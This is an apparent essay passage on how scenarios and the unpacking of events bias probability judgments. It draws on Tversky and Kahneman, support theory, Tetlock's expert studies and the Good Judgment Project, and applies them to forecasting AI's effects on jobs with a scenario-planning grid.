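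Some conjunction errors could be misunderstandings. People who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take it to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". But each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of a question, so this can't explain their answers. Tversky and Kahneman also tried a bet that didn't mention probability. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can appear only if the shorter sequence does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one.

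When two answers are inconsistent, that doesn't show which one is wrong. The students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes. If so, 2.2% may have been too low and the longer description was a useful reminder. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

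People make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and the share fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A scenario's author could ask in how many of 100 possible futures the cause occurs, and in how many of those the outcome follows. This may help less than it did with heart attacks, because 100 possible futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

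### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps. A company's AI learns to do most programming, the company uses it to speed up research, a foreign government steals it, and so on until two governments sign a treaty. Each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

If each step in the ten-step story is 80% likely, the chance that the first four all happen is only 41%. A reader who judges the story by its typical step may still feel about 80% sure of it, because no single step looks doubtful. For the whole story to have an even chance, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

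The remaining 89% is divided among ten ways the story can fail, one at each step. The chance of it failing at the first step is 20%, at the second 16%, and at the tenth less than 3%. The full story is likelier than a failure at any particular step from the fourth onwards, but much less likely than failure as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios bias judgment towards outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

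The 11% is the probability of the exact story. Its ending may be much more probable, perhaps 30%, because governments could sign a treaty for dozens of other reasons. Likewise, an improbable step in a story as detailed as *AI 2027* doesn't show that AI will develop slowly.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a future look too unlikely. If the early steps make the later ones likelier, someone who judges each step on its own and multiplies the results will underestimate the future's chance. A sceptic could also split the same story into 20 steps, still give each one 80%, and conclude that its chance is only 1%.

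### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

Simply imagining a future can make it seem likelier. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier experiments had asked people to explain an event, so the causes they came up with could have persuaded them. Carroll suspected a simpler explanation, that an event seems likelier once it is easier to picture.

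Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed many such experiments and proposed another explanation. To imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and look for information, in ways that disfavor the alternatives. For example, someone who spends a week imagining that AI replaces most clerks may read a report of layoffs at a bank as an early sign, and may not think to check how many clerks other banks are hiring.

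Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a possibility as true raises their confidence in it. The baseball fans who explained how the Montreal Expos might win became more confident in the team, and they didn't have to believe the explanation first. So an author can probably persuade herself of a scenario she wrote only as an exercise. Even a conditional question, such as how dangerous AI would be if progress were rapid, might make rapid progress seem likelier, though Koehler didn't test this extension of his argument.

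### Support theory

People's probability estimates also change when they split an event into the specific ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. One group put the chance that an American's death has a natural cause at 58%. Other people judged cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. This pattern, where the estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, is called subadditivity.

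Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for A and for B. If an event H can happen in two ways, H₁ and H₂, the theory also assumes that

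s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

Mentioning the ways an event could happen usually adds support for it, and judging each way separately adds more. Suppose the evidence stays the same throughout, and the support for an event starts at 3 and the support against it at 7, so its judged probability is 30%. If naming the ways it could happen raises its support to 4, its judged probability rises to 4/11, or 36%. If naming the ways it could fail to happen instead raises the support against it to 9, its judged probability falls to 3/12, or 25%.

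When people judge only two possibilities, the formula makes the answers add up to 1:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1.

This is true however biased the support is, so two probabilities that add up to 100% are no sign of good judgment. The sum may partly come from the way researchers ask the question. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* points out that someone who gives a number has to divide a 100-point scale between the two possibilities, which draws attention to the one she was neglecting. The two probabilities also don't always add up to 100%. In experiments that Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the total was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

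When there are more than two possibilities, people judge each one against "everything else" and tend to give everything else too little weight. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 Stanford students and staff about one course that an imaginary student had taken. They said the student's subject was economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and asked participants to judge the probability of each. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but only 7 of the 115 people gave totals of 100% or less. According to the paper, researchers have found the same pattern among doctors and options traders.

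The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suits all four subjects, than when it was physics or French literature. Evidence that fits several possibilities apparently makes people raise their estimates for all of them, although it can't make all of them likelier. News of a huge new data centre might have this effect on forecasts about AI, because it fits stories in which AI makes everyone rich, AI escapes human control, or investors lose their money.

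### Rescaling the parts

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a leading AI company will stop training new models for a year by 2035. She then divides this event into four possible main causes, which cover every case: a new law, an accident, a shortage of money and a shortage of electricity. She estimates the probability of each separately, and the four estimates add up to 45%. She still thinks there is a 70% chance of no pause, so her probabilities add up to 115%.

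She can repair the total by rescaling, which means dividing probabilities by the same number, but she has to choose which ones to rescale. She can divide all of them by 1.15, so that they add up to 100%, or shrink only the probabilities of the four paths until those add up to her original 30%.

| | Judged separately | Everything rescaled | Only the paths rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | 20% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
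| Accident | 10% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Shortage of money | 8% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Shortage of electricity | 7% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Any pause | 45% | 39.1% | 30% |
| No pause | 70% | 60.9% | 70% |
| Total | 115% | 100% | 100% |

Rescaling still leaves the chance of a pause at 39%, well above the 30% she started with. If she had split the pause into eight paths that added up to 65%, rescaling would have left her at 48%. She could raise the probability of almost anything by listing more ways for it to happen while keeping the chance that it doesn't happen as a single item.

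Rescaling only the paths avoids this, but it assumes that 30% was right. If she had never thought about electricity before, her first estimate may have been too low, in which case she should raise it. She can't tell from the arithmetic whether splitting the event reminded her of a real danger or just made the danger more vivid.

Rescaling can also leave the wrong proportions between the paths. Koehler and colleagues found that people neglect the alternatives more when the possibility in front of them has more support, so errors differ from path to path. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a different explanation, which implies that small probabilities suffer most. In this account, people call N cases to mind and then answer as if they had seen α extra cases in which the event happens and α in which it doesn't. If the event happens in a share p of the cases they think of, their average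 estimate is

(Np + α) / (N + 2α).

With N = 18 and α = 1, this is 0.9p + 0.05. The estimates for two opposite possibilities still add up to 1 (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05). But when an event is split into four parts, their sum includes the extra 0.05 four times instead of once, so an estimate of 30% for the whole becomes 45% for the parts, as in the example. By the same formula, the forecaster's 7% for an electricity shortage would correspond to 2.2% of the cases she thought of. Rescaling the paths to total 30% lowers the 7% only to 4.7%, which is still more than twice 2.2%. This account does not depend on vivid images. But with N and α fixed, it predicts the same total for every course in the experiment on students' subjects, so it would have to add that some courses bring more cases to mind than others.

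Coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5, an AI model from 2025, with 553 Americans who had forecast state results before the 2020 presidential election. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should add up to 100%. People's totals were off by 125 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's by about 0.1 points. GPT-5 also broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of the judgments that tested it, compared with 58.5% for people. A model like this could help forecasters find contradictions in their numbers. But Imannezhad and colleagues point out that a forecast of a 10% chance of rain and a 90% chance of no rain in London in December would be badly misleading, even though the two probabilities add up to 100%.

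### Splitting the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, tested unpacking on professional observers of world politics. They first found that experts who believed strongly in a general law of politics, and who liked settled explanations, were more likely to deny that history could easily have gone differently. For example, someone who believes nuclear weapons make leaders cautious may think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was always going to end peacefully.

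In one experiment, experts judged how likely peace and a violent ending had been during the crisis. Some judged violent endings as a whole, while others judged several kinds separately. Tetlock and Lebow found that the more effort experts put into exploring how history could have gone differently, the more likely they were to give too much probability to too many outcomes. This is awkward for anyone who recommends opposed scenarios, because the people who take several futures most seriously may also give them too much probability.

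Tetlock and Lebow nevertheless think the exercise can improve judgments about the past. Imagining in detail how the crisis could have ended violently can correct hindsight bias, and many experts can surprise themselves when they think through a particular what-if. Tetlock and Lebow therefore describe good judgment as a balance between the intuitions that come from asking why something happened and those that come from asking how it might not have. Forecasters don't know the outcome yet, so they have no hindsight bias to correct, and the same exercise can push their probabilities too high. Tetlock looked for this effect in scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan.

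Their distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified. Nobody knows how likely war really was in 1962, so if an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, we can tell that the probabilities are inconsistent but not which ones are wrong. Forecasters can overlook possibilities too, especially when they expect the future to resemble the present. Splitting an event into separate paths can help them if it reminds them of one they had forgotten, but it does harm if they already knew about all the paths and raise the total probability anyway.

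### Whether a second scenario cancels the first

An opposed scenario should undo some of this damage, because it gives the other side the same advantage. The evidence is fairly encouraging when people judge the outcome they explained first. After the baseball fans also explained how another plausible team could win, their estimate for the Expos returned to about 46%. But *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an earlier experiment by Anderson about firefighters, in which the second explanation weakened people's preference for the first without removing it.

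Support theory can show when two opposed stories cancel out. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to AI replacing most clerks by 2035, because the support in her mind is 3 for and 7 against. A detailed story in which it happens doubles the support for it to 6, and her probability rises to 6/13, or 46%. If a rival story then doubles the support against it to 14, she returns to 30%. But if each story instead adds 3 to its own side, she ends up at 6/16, or 38%. Adding equal support to both sides moves her towards 50%, even though neither story contains any evidence.

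A bigger problem is that two opposed scenarios usually leave out the futures between them. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to AI transforming the economy by 2035, 20% to AI progress stalling and 60% to gradual change. Writing a vivid story about each extreme doubles its support from 2 to 4, while support for gradual change stays at 6. The two extremes now get 29% each and gradual change gets 43%. Neither extreme has gained on the other, but both have gained at the expense of the future she considers most likely. The baseball result can't rule this out, because the fans could have kept the Expos at 46% and still taken probability away from teams that nobody asked them to explain.

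Having several good explanations can also make people feel that they know enough. Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why employees of a fictional burger chain kept stealing food. Giving more than one explanation made people more willing to put off a decision and look for information. But it also made some feel that they didn't need more data, since they already had several good explanations.

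None of these experiments were about the future of AI, but they suggest some simple precautions. Anderson found that describing both possibilities before seeing any evidence reduced bias as much as adding the opposite explanation afterwards, so it makes sense to sketch rival scenarios together instead of starting with a favourite. A forecaster should also write down her probabilities before she begins, including those for the less dramatic futures between the extremes. If her probabilities rise after she has written the scenarios, she can look for a new fact or a previously overlooked path that justifies the change, and return to her first estimate if she finds neither.

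## What forecasting tournaments show about scenario exercises

Most experiments on imagining and unpacking the future show that people's probabilities changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Forecasting tournaments can, because their organisers score forecasts against what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock helped test scenario methods in two such projects, with opposite results. In the exercises he describes in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), working through scenarios made experts' forecasts incoherent and apparently less accurate. In a randomised trial by the Good Judgment Project, which he ran with Barbara Mellers, 45 minutes of scenario training made volunteers' forecasts more accurate.

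### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. On a typical question, an expert divided ten points between three outcomes, such as a government losing strength at the next election, keeping it or gaining it. The experts usually had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. But according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they did barely better than giving every outcome a one-third chance, and worse than simply assuming that recent trends would continue.

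The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their experience did. Tetlock described them as hedgehogs or foxes, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and use it to explain as much as they can, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and more readily see the case for opposing outcomes. Foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

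Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, compares how much experts changed their views with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Foxes made 59% of the required change after a wrong forecast and 60% after a correct one, while hedgehogs made 19% after a wrong forecast and 80% after a correct one.

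Even foxes seldom took opposing views fully into account. Someone who might be wrong about how the world works should forecast an event by combining two cases:

P(event) = P(event if her view is right) × P(her view is right) + P(event if her view is wrong) × P(her view is wrong)

Collins reports that the experts almost always gave odds that assumed their own view was right. Suppose an economist is 70% sure that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. She thinks AI has a 5% chance of replacing most clerks by 2035 if she is right, and a 40% chance if she is wrong. Her forecast should be 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 15.5%, but if she forgets that she may be wrong, she will say 5%. This is a good reason to expect opposed scenarios to help, since a rival scenario makes the neglected case hard to forget.

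Hedgehogs did much better as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs believed in different big ideas, so their boldest mistakes tended to cancel out. In a seminar published as *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) also describes foxes as somewhat parasitic, because they pick the best parts out of hedgehogs' theories, and says they would probably not be as good without hedgehogs to draw on.

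### Scenarios for Canada and Japan

If foxes forecast better because they consider more possibilities, making hedgehogs consider more possibilities should improve their forecasts. Scenario consultants promise businesses something similar. Tetlock tested the idea by having his experts work through possible futures for Canada and for Japan's economy.

The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. When experts judged whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then judged a large number of more specific futures, which combined separatist election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness between the two sides. These probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes.

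Support theory can explain why the probabilities total more than 100%, but it does not predict that foxes would do worst. LeCompte reports that after imagining a scenario, specialists raised their estimate of its probability more than professionals judging a subject outside their own did. The effect was also larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, adds that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. Hedgehogs dismissed strange futures, which in this case protected them from the effect.

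When Tetlock pointed out to experts that their probabilities added up to more than 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to keep the proportions from the scenario exercise and scale them down to total 100%. According to Collins, this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs.

Rescaling can leave too much probability on the event that was split, as it did for the forecaster who split a pause in AI training into four paths. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, her probabilities for the paths to a break-up add up to 78%, but she still gives 80% to Canada staying together. Dividing everything by 1.58 to make the total 100% leaves a break-up at 49%. If Canada stays together, her Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.08 for her original forecast.

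The evidence that forecasts became incoherent is much stronger than the evidence that they became less accurate. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. Probabilities that add up to 209% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, but accuracy depended on events in two countries, and Quebec could easily have gone the other way. In 1995, 49.4% of voters there backed sovereignty, so it would have won if one voter in a hundred had switched sides.

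The experts had to judge a large set of overlapping stories, many of which ended the same way, so the exercise also wasn't a pure test of opposed scenarios. Comparing one story of break-up with one of recovery would give people fewer probabilities to inflate, but would still leave out the futures in between.

### Forty-five minutes of training

The Good Judgment Project had far more forecasters and questions. At the start of its first year, in September 2011, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Three groups had no training, three had scenario training and three had probability training. In each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and members of the third worked in teams. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes at the start of the year. The volunteers then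 forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and 85 of their questions closed in time to be counted.

The scenario module taught people to:

- generate new futures and actively entertain more possibilities
- use decision trees, which are diagrams of how events could branch
- question their assumptions and identify the main causes at work
- consider plausible best and worst cases, and give a range they were 95% sure would contain the outcome
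- avoid predicting too much change and avoid writing incoherent scenarios
- keep the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other, and cover every case, from adding up to more than 100%.

The probability module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to extend trends with care. It also warned them about overconfidence and about looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe, the same two problems that had affected the scenarios for Canada.

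Scenario training improved accuracy compared with no training (t(1056) = 3.25, p ≈ 0.001), and probability training improved it more (t(1053) = 2.23, p = 0.026). Mellers and colleagues also give average Brier scores, where lower is better, for different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
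| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
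| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mostly at the start. Averaged over the three kinds of group, it lowered the score by 0.04 in the first week, but by less than 0.01 in the middle weeks and in the last week. Probability training lowered it by about 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 later. A plausible explanation is that thinking of more possibilities is most useful before much news has come in. But the pattern could partly be chance, because Mellers and colleagues tested the effect of training as a whole at each stage, not this pattern, and the volunteers chose which questions to answer.

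An improvement of 0.04 is worth having. The untrained groups averaged 0.43 in the first week, about what someone would score by being 69% sure of every answer and right 69% of the time. To match the scenario-trained groups' 0.39, both figures would have to rise to 74%.

Training also improved calibration (F(2, 1586) = 3.16, p = 0.04). Volunteers in all three conditions were overconfident, but the untrained ones were more so. This test compares the three conditions together, so it doesn't establish that scenario training by itself improved calibration. Resolution also improved, with stronger evidence (F(2, 1586) = 18.50, p < 0.001). Pulling everyone's probabilities towards 50% would not have done this, so training as a whole must have helped people tell likely events from unlikely ones.

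It is uncertain whether probability training works better than scenario training. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reanalysed the first year using only the 384 people who had tried more than 30 questions. In this group, scenario training improved Brier scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, and the difference was not significant. Both kinds of training beat no training in both analyses, but probability training came out ahead of scenario training only in the larger one.

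### Why the trial can't isolate opposed futures

Only part of the scenario module, mainly the advice to think of best and worst cases, resembled holding opposed scenarios. The gain could have come from that advice, the rule about probabilities adding up to 100%, the warning about predicting too much change, or all three. The training could also have helped by making people try harder. In the first year, trained volunteers updated their forecasts more often, and Chang and colleagues found that this explained part of their advantage. Mellers and colleagues still found a benefit after allowing for the number of updates, but no comparison group spent 45 minutes on training unrelated to scenarios or probability.

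The project's purpose was to win a tournament, and Tetlock says he and his colleagues put in everything they thought might work. When asked which parts of the training mattered most, he said he had only hunches, and that finding out would take a much larger and more expensive tournament.

A rough calculation supports him. The test statistic for scenario training implies a gain of about 0.2 standard deviations over no training. If advice about opposed futures produced half that gain, an experiment would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Four groups (no training, the rule about 100%, opposed scenarios, and both) would require over 6,000 forecasters, about four times as many as the nine groups had in the first year.

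### Why scenarios seemed to hurt experts and help volunteers

The most important difference is probably how people used the scenarios. Tetlock's experts had to give every branch a probability, and each branch was another chance to overrate a vivid story. The volunteers usually had to give only the probability that an event would happen. On a yes-or-no question, that also fixes the probability that it won't, so the total can't reach 158%. A volunteer could still overrate a future she had imagined, but the module had warned her about this.

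The volunteers may also have imagined much less, since they learned some general advice at the start of the year and could then answer all their questions without writing a scenario. The trial shows that a short lesson about scenarios, including warnings about their dangers, led to better forecasts than no lesson, but it doesn't show that writing detailed scenarios improves forecasts.

The two groups also differed in how well calibrated they were at the start. Many of the volunteers were overconfident, so doubt was likely to help them. The foxes were already the best-calibrated experts Tetlock had, which made them more like Ben, the invented forecaster whose score gets worse if he moves towards 50%. The volunteers could also see their scores and revise their forecasts as news came in, while an expert who misjudged the chance that Canada would break up got no feedback until it was too late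 to help.

The two projects differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. But people who use scenarios to think about AI often resemble Tetlock's experts more than the volunteers. They spend hours on detailed futures, almost all of which involve great change, and many of them are specialists who pride themselves on an open mind. Under those conditions, the Canadian exercise harmed judgment most. If the same thing happens with AI, a workshop that asks for the probability of each story will get inflated numbers. Its organisers would do better to ask for a probability on one well-defined question, and to describe a future with little change in as much detail as the others, since a vague "business as usual" is easy to undervalue.

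Results from short-term questions about world politics may not carry over to AI. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, accepts this but thinks the methods that worked look like general skills rather than tricks for answering questions about foreign governments. He also calls it unpromising to rely only on imagining a detailed future and judging its probability by how plausible it seems. Six years later he was the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, but a scenario can be worth writing for reasons other than estimating its probability.

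Testing scenario methods on distant events can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that Tetlock's experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and about which countries would have nuclear weapons. The last of them could not be scored until 2022.

### Training in later years

Chang and colleagues say that the Good Judgment Project combined its two training modules into one from the second year, so it no longer taught scenarios separately. It later added graphics, quizzes and some political science, but the combined training never took more than an hour. The training improved Brier scores by 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These gains show that brief training can keep improving forecasts on new questions, but they provide no further evidence about scenarios, because everyone who was trained received the combined training.

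In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Using comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past events, was associated with better accuracy. Drawing on other political perspectives was associated with worse accuracy, as was looking back at earlier mistakes. The last result is probably because people review a forecast after it has gone wrong. The result for other perspectives could have a similar explanation, if people look for them when they are already struggling, but it is not evidence that considering the other side makes forecasts better.

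Researchers on the project also disagreed about open-mindedness. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* lists it among the main traits of accurate forecasters, along with cognitive ability and political knowledge. Chang and colleagues found that a test of open-minded thinking did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the four years, while some measures of cognitive ability did. Open-mindedness may matter, but less than the story of foxes and hedgehogs suggests.

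### Do accurate forecasters write more two-sided explanations?

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse what forecasters wrote, rather than relying on ticked boxes, which depend on what people think they did. The software scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on two kinds of complexity. Elaborative complexity means adding reasons that support the same conclusion, typically in sentences that begin with "moreover". Dialectical complexity means dealing with the tension between competing views, typically in sentences that begin with "however". The researchers used only each forecaster's first explanation for a question, so people did not score higher just because they had revised their view.

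One set of data came from a 2019 tournament, in which 485 people recruited online wrote 27,507 explanations. Another came from the Good Judgment Project and covered 1,948 cases of one person forecasting for one year. These are the correlations with accuracy:

| Feature of the explanations | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
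| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 (not significant) |

People who wrote more two-sided explanations were more accurate. Elaborative complexity, or how complicated an argument is for one side, was less closely linked to accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.11 in the 2019 tournament. Sounding unsure doesn't seem to fully explain the link with two-sidedness, because tentative words had almost no connection with accuracy in the larger project. Length explains some of the link, since longer explanations tend to score higher on every kind of complexity, but dialectical complexity predicted accuracy significantly better than word count did.

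These correlations are real but modest. A correlation of 0.20 means differences in two-sidedness account for 4% of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.28 means 8%. They also don't show that writing about the other side makes anyone more accurate. A well-informed forecaster knows more of the arguments on each side, so her knowledge could produce both the accurate forecast and the two-sided explanation. The software doesn't measure whether she took the opposing argument seriously or mentioned it before dismissing it.

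Random assignment to training provides a partial check, because training changed both accuracy and writing. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for length, training raised dialectical complexity by only 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, about as much as writing seven more words would. If training improved forecasts mainly through two-sided reasoning, one might expect a larger change, though forecasters could consider an opposing view without writing it down. Working in a team raised dialectical complexity by 0.08 points and improved accuracy about twice as much as training did, but teammates share news and correct each other's mistakes as well as disagree.

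Accurate forecasters also wrote less about the future and more about the past. In the 2019 tournament the correlations with accuracy were small (−0.09 for words about the future and 0.13 for the past), but Karvetski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Good Judgment Project. One question in 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, and another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017. The date of the last launch is a better starting point for a forecast, even though the explanation about Kim would make a better scenario.

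## Scenario planning in organisations, and its critics

The scenario exercises in Tetlock's book went wrong when experts had to say how likely each future was, because their probabilities could total 158%. Companies and governments that plan with scenarios usually skip that step. They ask whether a plan would work in each future, and change it if it would fail badly in any of them. Leaving out probabilities avoids the experts' error, but it also makes the method harder to test, because nobody can score a scenario that has no probability.

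### From a question to four stories

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces scenario planning to the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France used it for decisions whose effects would last decades. Herman Kahn, one of the pioneers, wrote scenarios about nuclear war at RAND. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and other companies took notice when Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, said they used it.

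The best-known version goes like this:

1. Choose a focal question, which is a decision with a date attached. For example, how should a labour ministry prepare for the effects of AI on clerks by 2035?
2. List the drivers, meaning anything that could change the answer.
3. Rank the drivers by how important they are and how uncertain they are.
4. Take the two that rank highest on both, and cross them to make a grid with four corners.
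5. Write a story for each corner that explains how the world got there, including early signs that would show it was on the way.
6. Test each possible strategy in all four stories.

The third step determines how the stories differ. The number of 50-year-old clerks in 2035 matters to the ministry, but it is fairly predictable because those people are already 41. It therefore belongs in all four stories. Planners can leave out a driver that is uncertain but unimportant.

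### A grid for AI

Two drivers that would rank highly are how fast AI's abilities improve and how fast people put them to use. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things. There are precedents for both slow and fast adoption. US factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

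Crossing the two drivers gives four futures:

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability growth** | Little change: AI in 2035 is somewhat better than today's, and most offices use it for small tasks | Tools everywhere: AI improves modestly, but companies reorganise around it and need far fewer clerks |
| **Fast capability growth** | Power in the laboratory: AI companies have systems that outperform experts, but law, habit and cost keep them out of most offices | Upheaval: AI can do nearly all office work, and companies switch to it within a few years |

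A grid like this can reveal a future that a single scale from slow to fast would miss. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find "power in the laboratory" especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what AI could do until companies decided to release it. In that scenario, a ministry that watched only unemployment figures would think that little was changing.

The ministry can now test its strategies. These scores out of 10 are invented:

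| Strategy | Little change | Tools everywhere | Power in the laboratory | Upheaval | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain clerks now | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4.75 | 2 |
| Pass a law that raises benefits automatically if unemployment jumps | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Wait, and review the evidence every year | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4.75 | 0 |

Retraining does badly in the upheaval scenario because AI soon takes the new jobs too. The benefits law does not do terribly in any scenario, which is what planners mean by a robust strategy. It would have to be in place before the layoffs, since Sarma and colleagues warn that building such systems takes years of legislative and administrative work.

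The average column gives each future a weight of 25%, so it assumes probabilities even though the ministry appears not to have estimated any. If the ministry thinks "little change" has more than a 53% chance, and divides the rest equally between the other three, waiting has the higher average score. The ministry may still reasonably prefer the law because waiting could end in disaster. But it can't tell how much average score it is giving up for this protection unless it has some idea of how likely the disaster is.

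### What the grid leaves out

The four corners leave out everything that doesn't depend on the two drivers. In an upheaval, one company could control the best AI or hundreds could. AI systems could follow instructions reliably or pursue goals that nobody gave them. These all count as the same future in the grid, although they call for very different policies. A third yes-or-no driver would double the number of futures to eight, and a fourth would make sixteen.

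The grid also gives each driver a single speed, so it can't show a future in which AI transforms programming but hardly affects hospitals, or one in which it improves quickly until 2030 and then stalls. Like any set of extremes, it leaves out the futures in between, such as moderate growth with moderate adoption.

The two drivers may also not be independent. Sarma and colleagues describe an argument that very capable AI could speed up its own adoption, for example by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. If so, "power in the laboratory" is less likely than it looks, or wouldn't last long. A grid gives all four corners equal space even if the drivers tend to move together.

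Other planners have chosen different drivers for the same subject. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five AI scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by how fast AI's abilities grow and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control its development. This arrangement separates futures that the ministry's grid groups together, but it doesn't separate slow adoption from fast.

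In its account of the method, CFG says it considered including as a driver "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. It set this aside because it judged that uptake depends heavily on other drivers, such as how capable AI is. It set aside job losses for a similar reason. But people who think AI will change society slowly doubt that capable AI leads quickly to widespread, productive use. Although CFG's stories do describe adoption, CFG takes one side of this major disagreement by choosing the drivers it did.

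### Whether scenarios change people's minds

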